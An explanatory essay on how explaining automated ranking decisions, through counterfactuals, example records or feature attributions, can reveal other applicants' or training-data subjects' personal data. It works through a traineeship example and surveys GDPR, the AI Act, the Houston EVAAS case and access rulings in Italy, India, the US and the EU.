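# When explaining an AI decision exposes or endangers other people

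## How an explanation for one person comes to contain another person's data

Employers, banks, landlords and universities use automated systems to help decide whom to accept. In many legal systems, a rejected applicant (the asker) can ask for the reasons. In the European Union, that right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's principal law on personal data. Often the reasons concern only the asker, whose income may be below a fixed limit, for example. But some decisions rank people against each other, and many systems learned their rules from real people's records. An accurate explanation can then contain a rival's marks, a stranger's file or a clue to who made a complaint. Each of these people is a third party, meaning anyone other than the asker and the organisation that gives the explanation.

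### Forty applicants and five places

A firm has five trainee places and forty applicants. A program takes three marks out of 100 for each applicant, one for a test, one for experience and one for a former employer's reference, and combines them:

score = 0.5 × test + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × reference

The five people with the highest scores receive offers without anyone at the firm reviewing them. Rana comes sixth. This is a ranked decision, meaning that places are limited, so one person's result depends on how the others scored.

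| | Test | Experience | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth candidate | 74 | 76 | 58 | 71.4 |
| Rana | 70 | 80 | 60 | 71.0 |

When Rana asks why she didn't get a place, the firm can give at least three truthful answers. It can tell her how a change in her own data would have helped, since one more point on the test would have raised her score to 71.5 and won her the fifth place. It can show her the record of the fifth candidate, whose four-point lead on the test outweighed Rana's leads on experience and reference. Or it can give her the cutoff of 71.4, the lowest score that won a place.

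Showing the record clearly discloses another person's data. Giving the cutoff does too, though less obviously. The cutoff of 71.4 is the exact score of the lowest-scoring winner, not a pass mark the firm set in advance. The number alone does not reveal the three marks behind it, since many combinations add up to 71.4. But suppose Rana knows the fifth candidate, who has mentioned getting 74 for the test and 76 for experience. Those marks account for 37.0 and 22.8 points, which leaves 11.6. Dividing that by the third mark's weight of 0.2 gives 58. Rana now knows how a former employer rated the fifth candidate, which the candidate may not know.

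Even the answer about Rana's own data reveals something about someone else's score, which is the cutoff. If a tie would not have won her the place but one more test point would have, the cutoff was below 71.5. Suppose the firm adds that she could also have got in with a better reference, and that she would have needed at least three more points for it. Two more would have brought her to only 71.4, so the cutoff was at least 71.4. Marks are whole numbers, so every score is a multiple of 0.1, and the other person's score must be exactly 71.4.

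### Kinds of explanation

The "one more point" answer is a counterfactual explanation, which *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) describes as the smallest change to the input that alters the outcome. Its example is a loan applicant who would qualify with 10,000 more in income. To be useful, the change should also be one that the person can make, which *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) calls actionability. That paper also discusses systems that return several different counterfactuals. It repeats a warning from earlier research, which Rana's arithmetic bears out, that a varied set of counterfactuals reveals where the boundary between acceptance and refusal lies and may also disclose sensitive information.

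In a ranked decision, a counterfactual explanation depends on other people's results. A bank with a fixed income limit can tell an applicant how far below it they fell without looking at anyone else's data. But "one more test point" is true for Rana only if the other thirty-nine marks stay the same. Next year, against a different forty, the same 71.5 might come third or twelfth.

An instance-based counterfactual is a counterfactual explanation that the system copies or builds from a real person's record. One example is the fifth candidate's record, which Rana was shown to illustrate what would have succeeded. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a refused person retrieves the nearest match from a database of accepted cases. Its schemes mainly aim to hide that person's details from the institution, and they protect the database to varying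 degrees. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that people easily understand explanations by example. The examples may be artificial or may come from the training data, the past records from which developers built the model. The review warns of a privacy breach when an explanation reveals actual records.

Feature attribution, a third technique, gives each input a number for its share in the result. Rana's 71.0 splits into 35 points from the test, 24 from experience and 12 from the reference, which is accurate but tells her almost nothing about why she lost. Attributions are more informative when they compare a person with a baseline. Compared with the fifth candidate, Rana's figures are −2.0 for the test, +1.2 for experience and +0.4 for the reference. They add up to −0.4, the margin by which she missed the place. This is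 a good explanation, but anyone who knows the weights can use it to work out the fifth candidate's scores. A deficit of 2.0 at a weight of 0.5 means four marks, so the fifth candidate scored 74 on the test. The firm could compare Rana with the average of all forty applicants instead, which would hide individuals better, but she would then learn how she differs from a typical applicant rather than from the candidate who finished just ahead of her.

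### Whose data an explanation can expose

Rana's rivals are the most obvious third parties. The fifth candidate is also her comparator, meaning another person whose data or result the organisation compares with the asker's to explain or test a decision. An explanation could reveal a rival's marks, rank and perhaps an employer's opinion of them to the asker, who may share a workplace, a course or a town with the rival. Leaving out the name gives limited protection because of linkage, which means identifying the person behind an unnamed record by matching it with outside information. If the firm posts the names of its five new trainees on its website, one distinguishing fact about one of them may be enough for Rana to work out whose record she has seen.

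Rivals also have a legal claim. EU Law Radar's *Case C-434/16, Nowak* summarises a 2017 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice decided that a person's written answers in a professional exam are that person's personal data, as are the examiner's comments on them. The ruling helped a candidate to see his own script. By the same reasoning, the fifth candidate's script is the fifth candidate's personal data, so Rana's request conflicts with a right of the same kind as hers.

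An explanation can also expose people in the training data, who are further removed from the person asking. Suppose the firm had fitted the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the records of two thousand former trainees instead of choosing them by hand. None of those people competed with Rana, and none would hear of her request, but an instance-based counterfactual could still show her one of their files. Data can leak less directly through membership inference, in which someone works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. If a lender built its model from the files of people who had defaulted, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they defaulted. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei and Wang, 2026) reports successful attacks of this kind on counterfactuals. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*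 (2023) cites a 2021 finding that feature attributions may also leak sensitive information about training data. People in the training data are exposed to anyone who asks for an explanation, and to any outsider who can query the system often enough.

Another group is the people who supplied information about the asker, such as referees, complainants and informants. What they supplied is mostly about the asker, who therefore has a strong claim to see it. Rana's reference mark of 60 is her own data, but if she has had only one former employer, it also reveals that employer's opinion of her. The same overlap occurs on a larger scale on work platforms. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) recounts how six Uber drivers sought access to information about matching, pricing and ratings. Passengers give those ratings, and a driver with few trips on a given day might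 well connect a low one with a particular passenger. For rivals and people in the training data, the asker is usually a stranger or an acquaintance with no grievance against them, whereas for a complainant, the asker may be the person they have most reason to fear.

The last group consists of people listed in audit files. An auditor who tests a system for discrimination needs the records of many people, often with details such as ethnicity or health that the firm would have no other reason to hold. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act makes such files easier to assemble. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it lets organisations that develop or use any AI system process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though it does not oblige them to look for bias. The people listed risk exposure to the auditor, the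 firm's own staff and anyone who later obtains the file, even if the person asking for an explanation sees none of it. Rana and the thirty-nine others may be in such a file themselves.

### The rights in EU law

The GDPR places the duty to answer on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, which in the example is the firm. Article 15 lets a person obtain a copy of the personal data that a controller holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to automated decision-making covered by Article 22 can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

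Two passages protect third parties. Article 15(4) provides that the right to obtain a copy "shall not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". Read literally, this limits only the copy, not the explanation. Recital 63 applies the same limit to the whole right of access and adds trade secrets to the protected interests. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.) Recital 63 also says that the result "should not be a refusal to provide all information", so a controller may withhold some information to protect a third party, but not all of it. Neither passage settles how much Rana should get.

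Article 22 concerns decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, which fits Rana's firm. Article 22 allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as it might for admission to a public university, that law must supply its own safeguards. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically take a decision outside Article 22. In a case that Turki describes, Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems had flagged possible fraud. For three of them, the court found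 that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention, partly because it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

To contest a decision usefully, a person needs enough information to show an error in it. Rana can check her own three marks and redo the sum. But suppose someone at the firm typed 76 for the fifth candidate's experience instead of the 74 in the file. The correct score is then 70.8 and the place should have gone to Rana, but she couldn't discover this from her own data.

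Article 23(1)(i) allows the EU or a member state to restrict these rights by legislation to protect "the rights and freedoms of others". The restriction must respect the essence of the fundamental rights at stake and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Rana's firm could rely on such a restriction only if a law already contained it.

Parts of this may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package in which the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. Turki reports that the proposal could restrict access requests made for purposes beyond data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Rana's request could easily look like one of those. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*,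 that position would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data, meaning records in which codes replace names but someone with extra information can still identify the people. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of a high-risk system under Annex III, which covers uses such as employment and education. A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amending regulation of July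 2026 postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless argues that the article's practical reach depends on the postponed sections, which apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The argument has some force, since those sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

### Four views of what Rana should see

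Some hold that Rana should see the data of the people the firm ranked her against, because she cannot otherwise show that the ranking went wrong. Others would limit the explanation to her own data, so that no rival loses privacy. A third group wants a court or regulator to examine the protected records in her place, an arrangement known as closed review. The Court of Justice of the European Union moved in this direction when it required controllers to hand disputed material to an authority or court, which then decides how much the person asking may see. Others think that redacted or grouped information, such as records without names or the average marks of the successful candidates, would tell her enough.

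## The view that people should see the data of those they were compared with

Rana came sixth only if exactly five applicants scored above 71.0, and her own file cannot show whether they did. People who want her to see the winners' data therefore argue that the winners' scores are part of the reason she was refused, and that a firm that shows her only her own marks has given her only part of that reason.

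A candidate named Paswan made this argument to India's Central Information Commission, which decides disputes over information requests to public bodies. His case concerned the marks of people appointed as income tax inspectors. "This is not third party information as my selection depends upon their marks," he wrote. The marks were information about other people, but he was right that they also determined his own result.

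How much Rana would need to see depends on the mistake she is looking for. The winners' total scores would show her whether the firm put the forty applicants in the right order. Their fifteen separate marks would let her redo the sums. To catch a typing error, such as a wrong 76 for the fifth candidate's experience, she would need the file itself. Each step reveals more about the winners, and legal systems that accept the argument differ in how much they let people see.

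### The Houston teachers' case

The best legal support for the view comes from *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a dispute over how Houston's public school district rated its teachers. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered a score called EVAAS (Educational Value-Added Assessment System), which a private software company, SAS, calculated for the district. For several years, growth in pupils' test results made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal.

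Broadly, SAS compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then calculated an index based on the ratio of the result to its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was. The index determined which of five ratings the teacher received.

| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
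| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

A simplified example shows how other people's data entered the rating. Suppose a class's scores grew by 10 points, the statewide average growth was calculated as 14.02 and the standard error was 2. The index is (10 − 14.02) / 2 = −2.01 and the rating is "well below". If the correct statewide average was 13.98, the index is −1.99 and the rating is only "below". The class's results are the same in both cases, and the error is entirely in the data of other teachers' pupils.

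In 2012 the district made poor value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the three school years from 2011 to 2014 it "exited" 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them. The union's president identified twelve members who lost long-term contracts over low scores, all of whom resigned, retired or moved to other posts without a formal dismissal. The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone on the score alone, but the court found that the record indicated otherwise.

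Nobody outside SAS could check the scores. The company treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the results, and it conceded that any teacher who tried to reproduce a score would fail. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

In a footnote, the court defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated by its own method, using properly working software and the right data, including correct test scores for "all other students with whom they are compared". Whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question. The most damaging evidence on accuracy came from the district, which had told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, and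 that might change every other teacher's report. The court concluded that "the accuracy of one score hinges upon the accuracy of all", so a teacher without the data behind all the scores could not verify her own.

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles a public school teacher facing dismissal to know the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. The Houston court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers whom the government dismissed over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeal court overturned those dismissals because the controllers could not have the samples tested for themselves. The Houston court let the teachers' claim on this point go to trial. It rejected their other claims, which were that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching, that the system was too vague and that it treated teachers unequally.

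The case was settled before trial. According to the teachers' union AFT, in *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals. The local union's president expected the settlement to end the practice, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

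Houston supports the argument's premise better than it supports disclosure. The court accepted that a relative score cannot be verified without the other people's data, but it did not order their disclosure. It said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The court weighed the teachers' interests against a company's commercial secrecy, so it did not have to decide how much the pupils' privacy mattered. The teachers also had a constitutional claim to jobs they already held with a public employer, whereas Rana was applying for a job at a private firm.

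### Public competitions in Italy and Sweden

Italy has gone further by giving candidates their rivals' papers. Its constitution requires public bodies to fill jobs by competition unless a law provides otherwise, as Busico explains in *L'accesso al pubblico impiego*. Public bodies must also publish the final rankings, although the national anti-corruption authority, ANAC, advises them to balance this duty against candidates' privacy. Candidates can also request the documents behind the rankings under a 1990 law on administrative procedure.

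The ombudsman for the province of Trento (Difensore civico di Trento) set out the principle in *Accesso agli atti concorsuali* (2020), drawing on rulings of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. People who enter a public competition agree to be compared with the other candidates, and their papers leave their personal sphere once they become part of the procedure. They therefore have no standing to object on privacy grounds when another candidate asks to see those papers, unless the request concerns sensitive data.

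The courts have varied in how much access they allow. Regione Siciliana (2024) describes a 2013 ruling in which the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, granted access to the papers of every candidate who had reached the oral exam. The person asking did not have to show that a later lawsuit was likely to succeed. Ten years later, according to Sapienza University of Rome's digest *Accesso agli atti documentale*, the same court was stricter and gave an unsuccessful candidate only the winners' evaluation sheets, because the other candidates' sheets would not help the case. Eight days after that, the Council of State let another candidate choose up to ten recordings of oral exams taken by people who had ranked high enough, at the candidate's own expense.

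The idea that competitors accept comparison doesn't easily explain these limits, because the candidate who came last accepted it as fully as the winner did. The courts withheld the other papers because the person asking did not need them. Accepting comparison therefore removes the rivals' objection to disclosure, but how much a candidate gets to see depends on what that candidate needs.

A court in the Swiss canton of Ticino relied on a more modest argument. According to Cantone Ticino's summary of the decision, a hired candidate has no overriding interest in keeping their name and the main facts of their education from rejected candidates, and embarrassment about what the others might find out is not a good enough reason for secrecy.

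Under Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, anyone can generally read documents that a public authority has received, including job applications, whether or not they applied for the job themselves. Secrecy rules make some exceptions. Because the Act is meant to let the public watch the government, access does not depend on what competitors have agreed to among themselves. Article 86 of the GDPR leaves room for such rules by letting public bodies release personal data in official documents under national or EU law that reconciles public access with data protection.

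### Candidates' marks in India

India's courts have focused on candidates' marks. Onkar Kalmankar applied to be a junior clerk at the district court in Pune and reached the interview but was not selected. He used the Right to Information Act, a 2005 law on access to information held by public bodies, to request his own marks and those of candidates 1 to 363. The district court refused. It later gave him his own marks, during the litigation, but his lawyer argued that he needed the others' marks to judge his relative position.

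India's Right to Information Act then exempted personal information that had no relationship to public activity, or whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, unless a larger public interest justified disclosure. In *Shri Onkar Dattatray Kalmankar v. Public Information Officer and Registrar* (2024), the Bombay High Court held that recruitment through a public advertisement was a public activity and that secrecy would only prolong doubts about the process. It ordered the release of all 363 candidates' marks in the written test, typing tests and interview. The judges distinguished marks, qualifications and experience from sensitive information such as medical details.

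In *Public Information Officer and Registrar v. Onkar Dattatray Kalmankar* (2025), the Supreme Court of India upheld the order for a slightly different reason. It accepted that marks may be personal information but held that the public interest required their disclosure.

Nine months later, in November 2025, the government brought into force an amendment to the RTI Act contained in India's new data protection law, as SFLC.in recorded in its *Statement on the Operationalisation of Amendment to the RTI Act* (2025). Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026) prints the old and new wording side by side. The exemption now covers "information which relates to personal information". The clause no longer includes the link to public activity, on which the High Court relied, or the public interest test, on which the Supreme Court relied.

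The Supreme Court's reasoning may still apply under another section of the Act. The Hindu reported a legal opinion, attributed to Attorney General R. Venkataramani, that this section still requires disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. He declined to confirm that he had written the opinion. Some officials have continued to decide cases as they did before the amendment. In April 2026 an appeals officer at India's securities regulator, SEBI (2026), relied on both Kalmankar rulings in a dispute over a request made after the amendment, without mentioning the change in the law. Supreme Today's *Disclosure of Marks of Selected Candidates in Public Recruitment Mandatory* (2026) reports a similar decision by the Central Information Commission that June.

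The legal basis for these decisions is uncertain while the Supreme Court considers challenges to the amendment. The court declined to suspend the new law in February 2026. At a hearing in August, it said the right to information and privacy need to be carefully balanced, as Roy reported in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* In October it agreed to consider a new request for a suspension and set a hearing for 17 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026).

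Marks alone would not reveal a badly graded paper. The Allahabad High Court reached a compromise in *Union of India v. Central Information Commission* (2026), decided under the old wording. A railway employee wanted two rivals' marks and photocopies of their answer sheets. The court held that a fellow candidate could have the marks, although a department might refuse them to an outsider. It said that inspecting the answer sheets was enough and that he had no right to copies, partly because copies could expose the examiners' names and signatures. If he found a wrong mark, he could sue, and a court could then summon the papers.

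This kind of inspection would let Rana find the mistyped 76 without taking a document away. It would make the winners' files harder to circulate, but she could still remember what a former employer wrote about someone she knows.

### Comparing colleagues in a discrimination case

A firm can calculate every score correctly and still discriminate, for example by marking the same experience more generously for men. Rana could not detect this from her own marks or from a correct ranking. She would need to know how the firm treated people with similar records.

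The US Supreme Court dealt with such a comparison in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university had denied tenure, a permanent academic post, to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor. She complained of race, sex and national origin discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates such complaints. The agency demanded her tenure file and those of five male colleagues who she said had been treated better.

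The university claimed a privilege to keep the academic reviews in such files confidential. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent* (1989) argued that the agency could not do its job without the reviews, and that the law did not permit courts to weigh its need for them against an employer's wish for confidentiality. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, the justices unanimously rejected the claim that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gave universities a right to keep the files secret.

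The US Supreme Court noted that the university was private, so comparators can lose confidentiality outside public employment too. The agency could demand the files because it was investigating a charge of discrimination, not because the comparators had taken part in a contest. The ruling therefore supports the view that comparators' records are necessary evidence, but since the files were to go to the agency's investigators, it does not establish that the rejected person must be the one who reads them.

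### Does entering a contest mean accepting disclosure?

The Italian principle is persuasive when candidates compete for a public job under published rules and know that the ranking will be public. Even then, it assumes that candidates who agree to be compared by examiners also agree to let the other candidates read their papers, which does not follow. Candidates can expect this where the law has long allowed it, but elsewhere the argument is circular because it assumes the permission it is meant to justify.

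For private employers this gap is wide. Rana's rivals may have applied without telling their current employers, and they had no reason to expect that an unsuccessful applicant would see their marks. Applying would not count as consent under the GDPR, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The firm could state in its next advertisement that finalists may see each other's marks. Applicants would then know what to expect, but those who need the job would have little real choice about accepting. The Indian courts' other argument, that the public must be able to trust public recruitment, is much weaker for five trainee places at a private firm.

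Rejected applicants have a better case for privacy than successful ones, at least under a simple scoring rule. Because the firm uses fixed weights, an error in the marks of someone ranked below Rana cannot be why she missed the place. Correcting it would leave her rank unchanged or lower it. She does not need to see the other thirty-four records unless she suspects discrimination.

This changes if the score depends on the whole group. Suppose the firm divides each kind of mark by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the forty applicants' marks are spread, before applying the weights. If the standard deviations for test, experience and reference are 13, 10 and 10, Rana's weighted differences from the fifth candidate give her a margin of:

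−2.0/13 + 1.2/10 + 0.4/10 = +0.006

Rana is now narrowly ahead. But if someone types 7 instead of 70 for the thirtieth-place applicant's experience, the standard deviation for experience could rise to about 13. Rana's margin would then fall to −0.02, and she would lose the place because of an error in the file of someone who was never close to winning it. In EVAAS, too, an error in one person's data could change other people's results, but on a much larger scale.

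Even Italy limits access to sensitive data. According to Sapienza University of Rome, a person who needs a document to defend a legal interest can usually get it if it contains only ordinary personal data. If it contains sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions, the document must be strictly indispensable. For data on health or sex life, the interest must also rank at least as high as the other person's right to privacy. But sensitive facts sometimes decide the result. If an employer reserves a place for a disabled applicant, a rival who thinks it went to someone ineligible needs that person's health data, which is among the data the law protects most.

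Even a list of marks without names can reveal facts of this kind. The candidate in the SEBI case asked separately for the marks of successful applicants in the "economically weaker section", a category that reserves posts for people from low-income families. The regulator already published marks by roll number, so anyone who knew a candidate's roll number could learn from a list for that category that the candidate's family was poor.

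The principle fails altogether for people who never entered a contest. Houston's teachers had applied for jobs, not to be ranked against colleagues, though newspapers elsewhere have published such rankings by name. Their pupils had only sat the tests their schools gave them. A lender's past customers did not enter a contest either, and nor did the people whose scores an expert in Vienna wanted in order to check an applicant's credit score. The rejected person may well need these people's data, but need is the only argument for disclosure here. That need can be met without showing the rejected person the data if someone else inspects it or if the organisation stops using the score, as Houston agreed to do.

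## The view that an explanation should use only the person's own data

The fifth candidate applied for a traineeship and got one. The candidate did not offer their marks as evidence for somebody else's complaint, and may never learn that Rana has complained. If the firm gives Rana the record and Rana passes it on, nobody can undo the disclosure.

Rana is also unlikely to be the only person asking. All thirty-five rejected applicants finished behind the fifth candidate, so the same record would help to explain every rejection. A firm that showed it to Rana would struggle to justify refusing the other thirty-four. The fifth candidate, who succeeded by the smallest margin, would therefore lose the most privacy.

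People who would limit explanations to the asker's own data also doubt that Rana needs the record. If she wants to know what kept her out and what to work on, the firm can tell her, without describing anyone else, that one more test point would have been enough.

### Finding the smallest change that alters the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a general method. They argued that an explanation can help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, or show them what to change to get a better result in future, and that none of these aims requires explaining how the system works internally. They wanted organisations to give counterfactual explanations to everyone, including people who were accepted and people whose cases a human had partly decided.

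Their definition assumes that some of a person's data had been different "and all other variables had remained constant". Many such changes could produce the wanted score, so the method looks for a small one. It searches for an altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real record, x′ is an altered version of it, f(x′) is the score the system gives the altered record, and y′ is the score the person wanted. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets how much the gap between the scores matters. The program finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The system's weights stay fixed throughout.

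The result depends heavily on how the method measures distance, since a point on a test and a pound of income are not comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the typical spread of that kind of data and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + …

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it for the test, the firm would find the median test mark, work out how far each applicant's mark is from it, and take the median of those distances. Suppose the figures for test, experience and reference are 8, 6 and 6. Rana needs a score above 71.4, and three changes to a single mark would achieve it:

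| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Test from 70 to 71 | 71.5 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| Experience from 80 to 82 | 71.6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Reference from 60 to 63 | 71.6 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

One more test point is the smallest change, so the firm would tell Rana that. If the test marks had been tightly bunched, with a median absolute deviation of 2, one test point would have counted as a distance of 0.50, and the firm would have cited two more marks for experience instead. The explanation shows Rana only her own marks, but the firm needs the other applicants' marks to choose it.

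Wachter and colleagues showed that a poor measure of distance can give unrealistic answers. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a measure that ignored the spread of the data gave a grade average of 8.4, about twice the top of the usual American scale. The measure based on median absolute deviation left the student's grades alone and gave an exam score of 34.9. Adding up the changes without squaring them tends to produce answers that alter only one or two facts, which are easier to understand.

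The paper claims only that counterfactuals are "less likely" to infringe trade secrets or other people's rights, because the organisation need not disclose anyone else's data or much about the algorithm. That caution was justified, because Rana could work out the fifth candidate's exact score from two counterfactuals, and later researchers have used counterfactuals to attack the privacy of training data. Still, a single sentence about Rana's test mark reveals far less than a rival's file would.

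The paper's legal premise, that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, has not lasted as well. The paper proposed counterfactuals as something organisations could provide voluntarily. In 2025 the Court of Justice found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h), though it remarked that telling a person how a change in their data would alter the result may be enough.

Counterfactuals can also help people contest a decision if the mistake is in their own data. Wachter and colleagues call this a "guided audit". Rana missed a place by one test point, so a single wrongly marked answer would have changed the result, and her test paper is the first thing to check. But if a person at the firm decides her case afresh and ignores the program, she gains little from knowing why the program rejected her.

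### When the other applicants improve too

One more test point would have won Rana a place only against this year's applicants, but she will probably take the explanation as advice for next year.

Suppose the firm again has five places, this year's winners don't reapply, and the six best rejected applicants do. Each has received an explanation like Rana's, giving the smallest number of extra test points that would have beaten 71.4, and each has gained exactly that number:

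| Applicant | Score this year | Extra test points | Score next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana | 71.0 | 1 | 71.5 |
| Seventh | 70.9 | 2 | 71.9 |
| Eighth | 70.7 | 2 | 71.7 |
| Ninth | 70.6 | 2 | 71.6 |
| Tenth | 70.3 | 3 | 71.8 |
| Eleventh | 70.2 | 3 | 71.7 |

Rana comes sixth again. The firm told all six applicants the truth and they all did what it suggested, but there are only five places. New applicants could push her down further. If none of the others had improved and nobody new had applied, she would have won a place without the extra point.

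Researchers call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse. In *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), Fonseca, Bell and colleagues simulated what happens to it over time when people compete for a favourable outcome, both with newcomers and with others who have also acted on advice. The advice stayed reliable under only a small set of the conditions they tried.

A firm could make the advice reliable by promising a place next year to anyone who scores 71.5. That would replace the ranking with a pass mark, and in the example the firm would have to take on six trainees. A bank with enough money to lend can make such a promise more easily than an employer with five places. If the firm makes no promise, it should at least say that the figure comes from a past round of applications. This warning does not reduce the rivals' privacy, but it leaves Rana with little idea of how much to improve.

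Even without competition, advice of this kind assumes a lot, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They pointed out that a change in a person's data is not the same as an action the person can take, and that one action may change several things at once. For example, Rana might gain two marks for experience by taking another job, but her new employer would then be the one writing her reference.

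Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treated each fact about a person as independent of the others. They argued that the effects of such facts on each other are difficult to work out and to explain to a layperson, and that independence is a sensible assumption when someone is looking for errors in a file. That defence works for Rana's test paper, because a marking error there would not affect her reference. It is weaker for advice, since people who try to improve one part of their record often change others. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, or calculating linked changes together, such as a new career and the income that goes with it.

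### What a person's own data cannot show about discrimination

If Rana's firm marks men's experience more generously than women's, a counterfactual will not reveal it. Any counterfactual treats her experience mark of 80 as a fact about her, even if a man with the same career would have received 84. With an 84, Rana would have scored 72.2 and won a place.

Counterfactuals are better at revealing discrimination when the protected characteristic is one of the inputs. In the law school experiment, the explanation for one Black student was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. This is direct evidence that race counted against the student. The explanations for white students didn't mention race, although the same network had produced their scores. Wachter and colleagues therefore warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged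 does not show that race was irrelevant. They thought large-scale statistical analysis was likely to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

Few employers would enter an applicant's sex or race into a scoring formula, so bias in hiring is more likely to be hidden. Two rejected applicants who suspected discrimination took their requests for other candidates' records as far as the EU's highest court.

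### Kelly's request for the other candidates' applications

Patrick Kelly had already seen his own marks when he asked for other people's. In December 2001 he applied for a master's course in social work at University College Dublin (UCD). UCD interviewed 87 women and six men, and offered places to the top 50 candidates. Three of the men received offers, including two who had ranked first and second. Kelly ranked 65th. He complained of sex discrimination, saying he was better qualified than the least qualified woman offered a place.

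O'Neill, the equality officer who decided the complaint in 2006, recorded what Kelly had learned from his own marking sheet. Kelly said candidates needed half the marks in two sections to get an immediate offer. That meant 22 out of 44, and he had 17. He also noticed that the interviewers had left the entry for placement experience blank, and said he had lost six marks in another section as a result. Kelly could see from his own data how far short he had fallen and where to look for an error, but not whether a woman who gave the same answers had scored higher.

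EU equality law divides the burden of proof in such cases. The person complaining must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. Kelly did not get past the first stage. The interviewers did not give evidence. O'Neill accepted that they had been rude and aggressive to Kelly, but found nothing to show that they would have treated a woman differently. O'Neill also cited an Irish Labour Court ruling which observed that those who discriminate rarely do so openly and don't leave the evidence where the complainant can get it.

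Kelly appealed, and in 2007 he asked for copies of the application forms UCD had kept, along with their attachments and the candidates' scoring sheets. The Irish High Court concluded that national law did not require UCD to hand these over unredacted, and asked the EU court whether EU law did.

In *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland (University College, Dublin)* (July 2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU sex discrimination directives gave a rejected applicant no specific right to information about other applicants' qualifications, even if he needed it to establish facts from which discrimination could be presumed. But the court added that a refusal to disclose could risk defeating the purpose of the rules on proof. It left the Irish court to decide whether this refusal did so, taking account of EU rules on confidentiality, including data protection law.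 The judges also noted that the university had offered Kelly some of the information he wanted.

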